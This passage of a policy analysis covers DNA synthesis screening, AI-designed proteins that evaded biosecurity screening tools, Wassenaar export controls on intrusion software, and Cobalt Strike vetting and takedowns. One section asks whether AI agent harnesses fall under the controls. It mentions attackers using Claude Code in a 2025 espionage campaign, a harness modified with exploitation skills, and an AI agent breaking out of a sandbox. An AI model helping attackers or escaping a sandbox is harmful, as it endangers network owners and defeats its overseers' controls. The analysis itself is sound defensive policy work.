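Benchtop machines make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence before the DNA is made. The 2026 policy builds the check into the machine, which restores screening for new equipment but not for machines that laboratories already own. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity specialist who criticised the July policy on high-risk research, sees these older machines as a continuing risk and points out that ordering synthetic DNA is not the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

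CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, notes that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, so laboratories that want to comply will be able to see which suppliers they may use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that an institution that ignores the list can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The government can also pursue violations as fraud against the government.

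The US screening requirements still depend on federal grants. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers may choose to screen every customer once they have built the system for grant holders. The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, because that would obstruct skilled individuals acting alone. However, a company with only privately funded customers has little reason to screen. The current US policy therefore loses much of the advantage of checking orders at the supplier.

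Even within its scope, the policy may lack funding. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening services, all "subject to the availability of funding". The bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he is not sure the money will arrive.

Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan bill, S. 3741, in January 2026, and the House has a counterpart, H.R. 10197. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants legislators to pass a merged version early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record keeping. Large DNA companies also support a law.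 They have a commercial interest in a universal rule because it would bind their cheaper competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a rule could also entrench big companies that can easily afford to comply.

An American screening law would also affect foreign suppliers, because they would have to screen to sell to US customers, who buy roughly 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Some Chinese suppliers, including the large genetics company BGI, already attest that they follow the IGSC protocol, although China had no national screening policy when Mehta and Hopkins were writing.

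Europe had no binding screening rule by mid-2026. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every business selling or making synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected adoption in 2027. The UK's guidance, published in October 2024, covers both sequences and customers but is voluntary. More than 50 countries have export controls that make some screening necessary, but these don't cover domestic sales, and they penalise a supplier only if regulators find that it shipped dangerous material abroad without a licence.

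### AI-designed proteins and the release of the evidence

Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but AI can now design proteins that differ from anything on a list of them. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and several partner organisations reported in *Science* that AI-modified versions of harmful proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers used. The study was done on computers and did not show that anyone had made a working toxin.

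The team handled the discovery the way security researchers handle a serious software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to understand the problem and write patches. The team published only after suppliers had widely adopted the patches. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, confirmed that four patched or upgraded tools performed well, but urged work on alternatives before AI design improves further. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein would do, whatever it looks like. The software would cover toxins first because they are the easiest case.

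The researchers still had to decide what to do with their data and code. Other scientists needed these to check and extend the work, but an attacker could also have used them. Some of the officials and experts the team consulted wanted full transparency, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, which releases it only to vetted users.

Applicants for access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into several tiers by potential harm, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Each approved user signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify material once the risk subsides and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft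 funded an endowment to keep the scheme running indefinitely.

This is close to what the NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers but could not get in time. Before publication, the Microsoft team settled who would run the system and who could have access. A non-profit organisation was willing to manage access, and the team did not wait for governments to negotiate. *Science* accepted the plan, and Microsoft believes it is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access of this kind.

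The problem was also easier than the one posed by H5N1 bird flu, because software developers could patch the weakness before it became public, while vaccine makers could do nothing comparable. Many of the people who most needed the details had already worked on the project, so they did not have to wait for a committee to approve their access. Microsoft's account does not include the number of outsiders who have applied or been turned away, so it is unclear how selective the scheme is. An approved user could still leak the files, but doing so would breach a signed agreement, and the bird flu plan never defined such an obligation.

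## Export controls on intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Microsoft could decide who saw its sensitive protein data because it held the files. A government can influence who receives a private company's product by requiring an export licence, as the Dutch government did for Fouchier's bird flu paper. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require licences for exports of certain hacking and surveillance tools.

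The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among states to control exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025) says it aims to promote openness and responsibility in the arms trade, so that no state builds up a destabilising stock of weapons. Members keep shared lists of munitions and dual-use items and revise them by consensus every December. The lists have legal force in a member state only once it writes them into its own law. The Arrangement had 41 members in 2013, and *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) puts the number at 42. The Arrangement's *Control Lists* page includes Russia as a member but not China.

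### Why surveillance software joined the list

When governments fell in the Arab uprisings of 2011, their archives showed that Western companies had sold them censorship and surveillance systems. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015) describes this history. Collin Anderson, a computer scientist who studies internet restrictions, submitted the comments with five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

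Campaigners had tried the courts. France opened a judicial inquiry into Amesys, a company accused of selling a surveillance system to the Gaddafi government in Libya, but it was unclear whether such cases would bring victims any redress. Export licensing offered a way to examine sales before they happened. France and the United Kingdom proposed two new controls, one on intrusion software and one on systems that monitor the internet traffic of whole populations.

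Documents leaked in July 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian maker of intrusion software, showed that its clients included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, as well as Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions.

### A definition in two steps

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) describes the control as having two steps. The list first defines intrusion software and then names the items that need a licence, which do not include intrusion software itself.

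A program counts as intrusion software if all of these statements are true:

- Its makers specially designed or modified it to hide from monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the computer.
- It extracts data, alters data, or diverts another program from its normal sequence of steps so that the device obeys instructions from outside.
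- It is not on a short list of exclusions: debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run virtual computers), copy-protection software, and tracking software that owners, administrators or manufacturers install to find lost devices.

The 2013 text required a licence for systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, meaning technical information and assistance.

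Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* applied this to the leaked manuals of Hacking Team and its competitor FinFisher. FinFisher's FinSpy program, which runs on the target's phone or computer, is intrusion software and needs no licence. However, a licence is needed for the server that collects data from infected devices and for the console on which an officer views the list of targets. The control also covers FinFly ISP, a device inside an internet provider's network that inserts FinSpy into files as people download them.

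This indirect approach left researchers free to exchange malware samples, which they must do to build defences. Two general notes narrowed the control further. One exempts software that anyone can obtain without restriction and install without substantial help from the supplier, and the other exempts technical information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

### The American proposal of May 2015

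The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its version of the controls in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would require exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau withdrew the usual exemption for mass-market software and named penetration-testing products among the controlled items. It also interpreted technology for developing intrusion software to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices".

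The bureau planned to favour some applicants, including US companies' subsidiaries in most countries and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other cases individually, partly on human rights grounds. But by default, it would refuse applications for any item with "rootkit" or "zero-day" capabilities. Penetration testers and researchers work with both rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a computer, and zero-day exploits, which are code that takes advantage of flaws that have no patch yet.

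Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, gave some of the most detailed objections. Bratus (2015) explained that many of his graduate students were foreign, so sharing controlled information with them could count as an export. The exemption for published research would not have helped, because manufacturers often let his group examine their devices only under confidentiality agreements. His work on the security of electricity-grid equipment had depended on such an agreement.

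He also listed defensive products that fitted the wording. Malware sandboxes, in which analysts run captured malware to see what it does, are specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. The networking company Cisco had released an exploit against the TeslaCrypt ransomware so that victims could recover their files. That exploit met the definition of intrusion software, so a tool designed to deliver it would apparently have needed a licence. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by making the vulnerable program open the Windows calculator, and even this harmless demonstration could meet the definition because it diverts the program from its normal path.

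Bratus concluded that the proposed rule would favour attackers because it restricted tools that automate the generation and handling of exploits. Defenders depend on automation because they protect whole organisations or large parts of the internet. In the terms used earlier, he expected a selectivity below one. He had no measurements, but it is plausible that the rule would favour attackers, since a criminal would not apply for a licence.

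In a conference call, a bureau official said that vulnerability research would not be controlled, but that the rule would cover software used to develop zero-day exploits for sale. Researchers use the same software to show that a flaw is genuine, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) objected that the two products differ only in whether they are for sale. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) also connects intrusion software with vulnerabilities and exploits, which governments had not previously regulated.

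Companies also complained. Rapid7 (2015), which makes the penetration-testing framework Metasploit, described the licence requirement as restrictive. Google warned that the rule could hurt legitimate research (Vijayan, 2015). Although it has a team of lawyers, the company asked for a simple flowchart showing when it would need a licence, and it argued that the scope could only be corrected at Wassenaar itself (Google, 2015).

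Rights groups that had supported the control also wanted a narrower version. Anderson and his co-signatories asked the bureau to restore the mass-market exemption and issue broad licences for penetration-testing tools with non-governmental users. They wanted the restriction on development technology to apply only to transfers made to governments or for military or police purposes. The bureau had said it expected to grant broad licences to certain users, but a small research team would still have had to understand the rules and apply for a licence.

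### Back to the negotiating table

The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters mainly objected that the entries were too broad, burdened legitimate trade and could cripple research. The US government dropped the proposal and spent 2016 and 2017 renegotiating the Wassenaar text. In December 2017 the members agreed three changes:

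- "Command and control" replaced the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software. A malware sandbox communicates with the program inside it but does not direct an attack.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Disclosure means reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for getting it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information with those responsible for dealing with an attack.
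- Ordinary software updates became exempt if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them.

The United States took almost four more years to issue its own rule, in October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and the bureau clarified it that May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. The rule controls the items on the Wassenaar list, but a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies export them to most destinations without applying for a licence. In the version current in August 2026, given in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the exception depends on four factors.

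| What the exporter must consider | When the exception is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Destination | The country is under a near-total embargo, such as Iran or North Korea |
| Government users | The government is on one of several US lists of concern, with narrow exceptions such as some national incident-response teams |
| Private users | The user is in a country such as China or Russia, unless it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary, or the export serves vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
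| Purpose | The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission |

"Government" includes people acting on a government's behalf, and utilities in which a government holds at least a quarter of the voting shares. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) give the example of an American security specialist who wants to train a partner company's staff in a country of concern. She can share controlled software with the company's incident responders under the exception. If local officials attend and the training gives them access to the software, she needs a licence.

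The bureau estimated that 1,010 shipments a year in the new product categories would qualify for the exception and 50 (about 5%) would need a licence application. It put the cost of paperwork for all the affected categories at $2,520 a year, assuming half an hour for each application. These figures suggest a much lighter burden than the 2015 proposal, but the bureau extrapolated the shipment numbers from general trade data. The paperwork estimate also leaves out legal advice, delays and research that people abandon because they can't tell whether they need a licence.

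### Three items under the three texts

A surveillance firm's server, a framework for testing exploits and a researcher's report to a foreign manufacturer all involve intrusion software. Of the three, only the server clearly belongs to the trade that France and Britain wanted to control.

| Item | Wassenaar text of 2013 | US proposal of 2015 | US rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinFisher's control server | Controlled | Licence for every destination except Canada | Controlled, with a licence needed for governments of concern |
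| Open-source exploit framework | Exempt because it is public | Exempt if published | Exempt if published |
| Closed commercial exploit framework | Controlled unless sold without restriction or substantial support | Licence for every destination except Canada | Often controlled, but the exception covers most customers |
| Confidential report explaining how to exploit a flaw | Possibly controlled as development technology | Probably needs a licence if it explains how to build a reliable exploit | Exempt when sent to those responsible for fixing the flaw |

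The server is the easy case. Its function is to direct FinSpy and collect stolen data, so every version of the wording fits it.

Metasploit performs some of the same functions. A tester can use it to launch an exploit and take control of another computer. Anderson thought it was exempt because anyone could download it, but a closed product with similar abilities may need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security now controls penetration-testing products designed to launch exploits that meet the definition, but not port scanners or vulnerability scanners that only look for flaws. Nmap, a port scanner that Bratus had feared the 2015 proposal would cover, is therefore not controlled.

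The exemption for public software protects open research, but it also lets a developer avoid the licence by releasing a tool to everyone, including attackers. A company that keeps its code private and chooses its customers remains subject to licensing. This approach makes sense if the aim is to police a secretive trade in surveillance products, but it offers no protection against freely available attack tools.

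Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's router and sends the company her exploit, with an explanation of how to make it work reliably. The exploit was never a controlled item, but the explanation would have been a problem in 2015, when the bureau wanted to control information needed to build an exploit that reliably defeats a device's protections. Bratus noted that manufacturers care most about flaws that can be exploited reliably, since existing protections already block the others. Under the current rule, she can send the company both without a licence. If she sent the same explanation privately to a researcher with no responsibility for fixing the router, the disclosure exemption would not apply, though another might.

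### Why Britain and the EU caused less alarm

EU member states, which then included the United Kingdom, began applying the 2013 text at the start of 2015, several months before the American proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called their rules notably less restrictive than the US one. The UK version did not try to control exploits themselves, vulnerability reports or fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program unexpected input.

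The main reason is probably that the Europeans kept Wassenaar's general exemptions, while the US bureau removed the one for mass-market software. The bureau also added a presumption against zero-day capabilities and remarks about proprietary research, which the Wassenaar text did not require. The American rule on sharing information with foreigners then extended the problem to university laboratories and company offices inside the United States.

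Many researchers also remembered the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software. The UK had handled the overlap between intrusion software and encryption more quietly, and by 2012 it was already controlling exports of FinFisher's product because it contained encryption.

The European rules may still have done harm, even though they caused less alarm. The foundation thought even the original definition risked covering common research tools, and it invited researchers whom the European rules had hindered to describe their experience. Privacy International had cautiously welcomed the controls in 2013 but had warned from the beginning that member states could misread them, according to its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*.

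The EU later added a control that depends more on how a product is used. The European Commission (2016) proposed reforming the EU's export rules to help prevent surveillance and intrusion systems from being misused to violate human rights, and the reform became Regulation 2021/821. The EU's list of dual-use items is in the regulation's first annex. The September 2025 version, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), still implements the Wassenaar controls.

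Article 5 of the regulation also covers unlisted products for covert surveillance, so a company cannot escape control just by designing a product that falls outside the technical definition. Such a product needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter who discovers through its own checks that the buyer plans such use must notify the authorities. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) notes that the regulation still applies in Northern Ireland after Brexit.

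### The case for the controls

Supporters can argue that surveillance companies are unusually easy to regulate. Anderson contrasts FinFisher with BlackShades, a spying program that anyone could buy for $40. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 per target and said it sold only to governments. Its customers also depended on the company after the sale. A 2010 contract for an infection system in Oman included 45 paid days of planning, installation and training, plus a year of updates.

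Such a vendor knows where its product is and can stop supporting it. This makes the product easier for a licensing authority to control than a downloadable tool, and harder to resell secretly. These products work only while antivirus companies know little about them, so the vendors also have a commercial reason not to release them widely.

A ban on such a product would also do very little harm to network defenders. Anderson found nothing in FinFisher's or Hacking Team's products that could help anyone strengthen a computer system. If *B*, the benefit to defenders, is near zero, a restriction can do more good than harm even if it stops only a small share of the abuse. Police forces use these products in lawful investigations, but a licensing authority can allow those sales while refusing others.

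Anderson and the rights groups added that licensing makes a secretive industry more visible to governments, even when governments approve the sale. They accepted that licensing would not end the trade, because companies in countries outside the Arrangement could continue to sell. But they thought vendors in member states often made the more sophisticated products.

Some later events support the case for the controls. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export authorisation, so the company had to seek a separate licence for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which was already insolvent, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The controls gave both governments a law to enforce. However, Italy acted only after a leak had exposed Hacking Team's clients, and the German investigation followed a complaint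 from campaigners. Neither case shows that abusive governments did less spying.

Governments also had substitutes for FinFisher. People linked to governments have used BlackShades and the similar program DarkComet against dissidents, and both were exempt from the controls because their sellers offered them openly. Anderson considered them less effective and thought their success depended on the attacker's persistence and the victim's mistakes. If so, a government that could no longer buy FinFisher would lose some capability but not all.

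### From the tool to its user

The drafters had reason to begin with technical function. According to Privacy International, members can add an item to the Wassenaar list only if they can specify it clearly and objectively, which is hard when surveillance technology resembles ordinary civilian technology. A customs officer can more easily check whether a program sends commands to an infected phone than whether its buyer respects human rights.

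The parallel control on network surveillance shows that a technical definition can work. It covers only systems that operate at the scale of a city or country and combine several abilities, including searching for individuals and mapping their relationships, so it excludes firewalls and marketing systems. This part of the 2015 proposal drew far fewer comments than the part on intrusion software. No comparable set of technical features distinguishes attackers' intrusion software from testers', because both groups need to evade protections and run code on someone else's machine.

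The negotiators therefore kept the technical definition as a first filter and used purpose, user and destination to separate out most legitimate trade. DNA suppliers similarly compare each sequence with a list, then investigate the customer if the sequence raises concern. But suppliers must investigate every such customer, while an exporter using the American exception decides for itself whether the exception applies, without filing an application. The check on unauthorised use also covers only what the exporter knows or has reason to know, so a buyer who lies convincingly may pass.

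### Would the wording cover an agent harness?

Under the current text, whether a harness is controlled depends on whether its developers specially designed or modified it to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. A general coding harness such as Claude Code would almost certainly fall outside the controls, even though attackers used it in the 2025 espionage campaign, because incidental usefulness to attackers does not make a product controlled. An MCP server that only runs Nmap should also fall outside them.

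A harness built for penetration testing could be subject to the controls. If it directs a model to write exploits that defeat a computer's protections, launches them and controls the compromised machine, it performs all three listed functions. The attackers who added a pack of exploitation skills to Cairn may have "modified" it in the relevant sense, even if the original was not controlled. A skill that explains how to develop such exploits might count as controlled technology.

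Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security leaves unclear whether some penetration-testing tools count as intrusion software. The guidance exempts penetration-testing tools that were not designed to avoid detection, but the definition of intrusion software also covers software that defeats protective measures, even if it is easy to detect. An easily detected AI agent that breaks out of a sandbox could therefore be exempt under the guidance but still meet the definition.

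Even a harness that fits the definition may escape the control for other reasons:

- **It is public.** US export rules do not apply to published software, so anyone may send the open-source version of Cairn abroad.
- **It contains encryption.** The bureau keeps products with certain usable encryption functions under its older encryption rules, which have their own exceptions. Many modern programs encrypt their communications.
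- **It stays on a server.** The bureau does not regard running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States as an export, even when the client is overseas. A company that let foreign customers direct a hosted harness might make the same argument, although the guidance discusses only a tester who runs the software for a client.
- **It comes from a non-member.** ThreatBook is Chinese, so Wassenaar commitments do not govern its sales of CyberStrikeAI Pro.

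The entry also has no specific provision for the AI model that supplies much of the skill. The US government addressed models separately in its June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models. The clearest case for a licence would be a company in a member state sending a government of concern a closed attack harness that lacks the encryption functions covered by the older rules. That company would be far more like FinFisher than like the operators of Cairn, who downloaded a public harness and changed it themselves.

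## Cobalt Strike: vetting buyers of a penetration-testing product

Like FinFisher, Cobalt Strike is a closed commercial product whose vendor chooses its customers. Both Cobalt Strike and Cairn help people who defend networks, and criminals have adapted both for attacks.

Testers use Cobalt Strike for adversary simulation, also called red teaming. They imitate a skilled intruder to see whether a client's security staff notice and respond, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for unpatched flaws and bad settings. To start a simulation, the tester gets a small program called Beacon running on one of the client's computers. Beacon contacts a control server that the tester operates, and the tester can then use Beacon to explore the network, move to other machines and copy files.

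Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, writes in its compliance statement that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", and accepts that the potential for misuse grows as the product gets closer to that goal. The realism that helps a bank's security team test its defences also helps criminals attack the bank. Fortra can't remove that danger without making the product less useful for testing, so it tries to control who gets a copy.

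### Who can buy a licence

Strategic Cyber launched Cobalt Strike in 2012, and Fortra, then called HelpSystems, bought it in 2020. Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deception and checks foreign applicants against US lists of prohibited parties. It also considers where applicants are and whether they have a plausible use for the product. Only approved applicants can download it. The trial version is worse at evading defences than the licensed version, which adds a customer identifier, or watermark, to the files it generates.

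Export law requires some of this checking. The US Commerce Department put Cobalt Strike under its encryption controls, which limit which countries and kinds of users may receive it. Fortra reports every export sale and foreign trial to the government.

Strategic Cyber LLC described a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The department's identity and location raised no concerns, but the staff refused because they could not see why it would need the product. A few days later they received an oddly worded follow-up under the name "Minolta Copier". They concluded that someone had hacked the department, and called to warn it. By considering the buyer's purpose, the staff had stopped a request that an identity check might have let through. This worked because a small police department is an unlikely customer. An intruder writing from a security company's account could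 have given a more plausible reason for wanting the product.

Bob Erdman of Fortra's research and development department said in *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that the company turns down about as many licence requests as it fills. That is a much heavier burden than DNA suppliers place on their customers, but the refusal rate doesn't show how many rejected applicants were attackers. Fortra once refused to sell a copy to Microsoft, whose investigators wanted to understand the tool.

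### How criminals got it anyway

Criminals steal older versions of Cobalt Strike and alter them to run without a valid licence. The UK's National Crime Agency says these "cracked" copies have circulated on illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s and describes them as the "go-to" intrusion tool for people building an attack. They require little money or skill, partly because Fortra's free training guides and videos for the legal product also help people who would never pass its checks.

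In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also saw people acting for the Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian governments use cracked copies.

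### Metasploit and the case for open release

Rapid7's Metasploit has been openly available since 2003. The company also sells an extended version, but anyone can download, run and modify the free one, so Rapid7 doesn't need to decide whether a prospective user, such as a police department, has a good reason to want it.

Supporters of open release argue that attackers will get such tools anyway, so defenders should be able to study them too. A security team can read Metasploit's code, run it against its own network and write rules to detect it. Happe and colleagues connect this view with "full disclosure", the practice of publishing flaws or tools to force defenders to act. Software vendors and emergency response teams usually prefer to hear about a flaw privately and fix it before publication. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but the set was curated and a human still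 had to direct the exploits at a target.

The threat intelligence company Recorded Future reports in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) that security products can sometimes detect open-source remote-access malware more easily because its code is public. But defenders can also study a closed tool by capturing copies. Microsoft and Fortra analysed about 50,000 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft's antivirus software treats every version as malware, licensed or not.

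Access to the code also helps defenders only to a limited extent. Cobalt Strike users can disguise Beacon's traffic with profiles, the most common of which imitates jQuery, a code library found on millions of websites. A defender who understands the program still has to recognise the disguise a particular attacker has chosen.

Despite vetting, Cobalt Strike was more common than its open competitor, Metasploit. In 2025, Recorded Future linked more than half of the control servers it found for offensive security tools to Cobalt Strike, and just over a tenth to Metasploit. These counts include legitimate tests, and attackers may prefer Cobalt Strike's features. They might have used it even more if Fortra had given it away.

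### The 2023 court order

Fortra's restrictions became more useful when investigators used them to find stolen copies. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association of health organisations that share information about threats, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies. The plaintiffs relied mainly on copyright, because the criminals were running Fortra's software without permission and some of their ransomware contained Microsoft's code.

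Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, explained on the podcast that copyright was so effective because US law generally protects hosting companies from liability for what their customers do, but makes an exception for copyright claims, which carry large financial penalties. The court order also made the process much faster than the usual exchange of notices.

Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* and the podcast describe how the investigators found the servers:

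1. They gathered the addresses of suspected servers from Microsoft's antivirus software, internet scans and other sources.
2. Their software contacted each server, downloaded its Beacon and read the watermark.
3. It compared the watermark with Fortra's list of more than 200 illegitimate ones. Some were forgeries, while others belonged to customers who had lost control of their copies.
4. If the watermark was on the list, the system sent the hosting company a notice suited to its country's laws. It sent a couple of thousand emails a day.

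The order also let Microsoft seize internet domains and redirect their traffic to its own computers. Infected machines then contacted Microsoft instead of the criminals, so Microsoft could identify victims and pass the information to people who could help them.

### Operation Morpheus and the 80% figure

Police forces from seven countries, including the UK, the United States and Germany, carried out their own operation from 24 to 28 June 2024. The UK's National Crime Agency led it, and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated it. The police reported servers to hosting companies and took some down themselves. Europol's announcement, which Fortra reposted as *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024), gives the same totals as the National Crime Agency.

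In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported an 80% fall in unauthorised copies of the tool over two years. The published results measure different things.

| Result | What investigators counted | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: down 25% worldwide and 50% in the US (Microsoft) | Cracked servers that Microsoft's scans detected per day, from a starting level of nearly 1,000 | Servers the scans could not find |
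| 2023: down by about two-thirds (Microsoft) | Victims' internet addresses infected by servers on seized domains | Victims of other servers |
| 2024: 593 of 690 taken down (National Crime Agency) | Reported server addresses that were offline by the end of the week | New servers the criminals set up afterwards |
| 2025: down 80% (Fortra) | Unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" | The starting number and the counting method, which Fortra does not give |

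Fortra's 80% figure may come from the same daily scans. In August 2024 Jason Lyons, who led Microsoft's investigation, said on the podcast that the daily count had fallen from about a thousand to "a couple hundred". But in the same interview Erdman said only that the count had fallen by more than 50%.

A daily count can fall sharply even if criminals set up as many servers as before. Suppose they start ten a day and each survives for 100 days, so about 1,000 are running at any time. If takedowns cut survival to 20 days, only 200 will be running, a fall of 80%. Fortra reports that the average time from detection to takedown had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Faster takedowns probably explain at least some of the reported fall. They hurt attackers, who lose contact with infected machines when a server disappears, but they aren't evidence that people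 launched fewer attacks.

### Where the attackers went

Criminals first moved their servers from the United States, where hosting companies respond quickly to copyright notices, to China and Russia, according to Microsoft. The *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* from Bridewell, a British security company, found that 42.3% of Cobalt Strike servers were in China in 2025, mostly at three large cloud providers.

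Attackers could also change tools. The security company Bishop Fox released Sliver, an open-source penetration-testing framework, in 2020, and Darktrace's *Sliver C2* (2024) describes it as a popular alternative to Cobalt Strike among attackers. The strongest evidence of a switch is in *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers and counts those it identifies in each half-year.

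| Control servers identified | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| Havoc, another open framework | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| These three together | 5,870 | 4,475 | −24% |
| All malicious control servers | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Sliver, a free alternative, gained 1,104 servers, and Cobalt Strike lost 2,341. If every additional Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike server, Sliver made up for 47% of the loss. But some of the new Sliver operators may never have used Cobalt Strike, and some former Cobalt Strike operators may have switched to other tools. Spamhaus says that takedowns, a change of tactics or both may have caused the shift.

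The three frameworks together declined by 24%, less than malicious servers as a whole, so the campaign against Cobalt Strike doesn't explain the overall fall. The longer record is no more encouraging. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) reported a 41% decline in Cobalt Strike misuse, while the total number of control servers fell by only 6%. The total then rose by 56% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, before returning to roughly its earlier level.

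Bridewell's figures suggest less switching. Sliver's share of the offensive tools Bridewell tracked rose from about 15% in 2024 to 23.2% in 2025, while Cobalt Strike's fell from 42% to 38.4%. But the total number of servers tracked fell from more than 15,000 to 10,272, so the number of Sliver servers may have barely changed. The report also gives two incompatible totals for Cobalt Strike in 2025, more than 6,000 and 3,944, so it is weak evidence either way.

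Some attackers now avoid specialised tools altogether. ReliaQuest's *Top Cyber Attacker Techniques, December 2025–February 2026* (2026) found that remote-management programs had become attackers' preferred means of control. Defenders can't simply treat these programs as malware, because IT departments use them to look after computers. Lyons said on the podcast that there is always another tool to replace the last one his team took down.

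Cobalt Strike was still among the ten most common malware families in the first half of 2026, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

None of these trackers counts attacks, and one server can control a single victim or thousands. The fall in victims' addresses that Microsoft reported in 2023 is closer to a measure of harm, but it covers only seized domains. The evidence supports a large reduction in cracked Cobalt Strike servers, but not in attacks overall.

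### What vetting achieved

Vetting stopped some attackers from buying Cobalt Strike, including whoever was writing from the police department, but it could not stop them from using a stolen copy. One good cracked copy can supply any number of criminals, so by the time ransomware groups had adopted the product, checking new buyers did little to limit its abuse. Honest applicants whom Fortra refused still had to do without it or find another tool. Vetting alone may therefore have hindered defenders more than attackers, although nobody has published the figures needed to tell.

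Vetting became more valuable once investigators began pursuing stolen copies, because it had given Fortra a record of which copies were legitimate. Investigators could use this record to shut down unauthorised servers without disrupting licensed testers. Boscovich said that nobody within US jurisdiction had contested a takedown, which is some evidence that few takedowns were mistaken, though criminals would be unlikely to contest one anyway. The direct burden on defenders was probably very small, so the takedowns could be highly selective, hindering attackers much more than defenders, even if many attackers switched tools.

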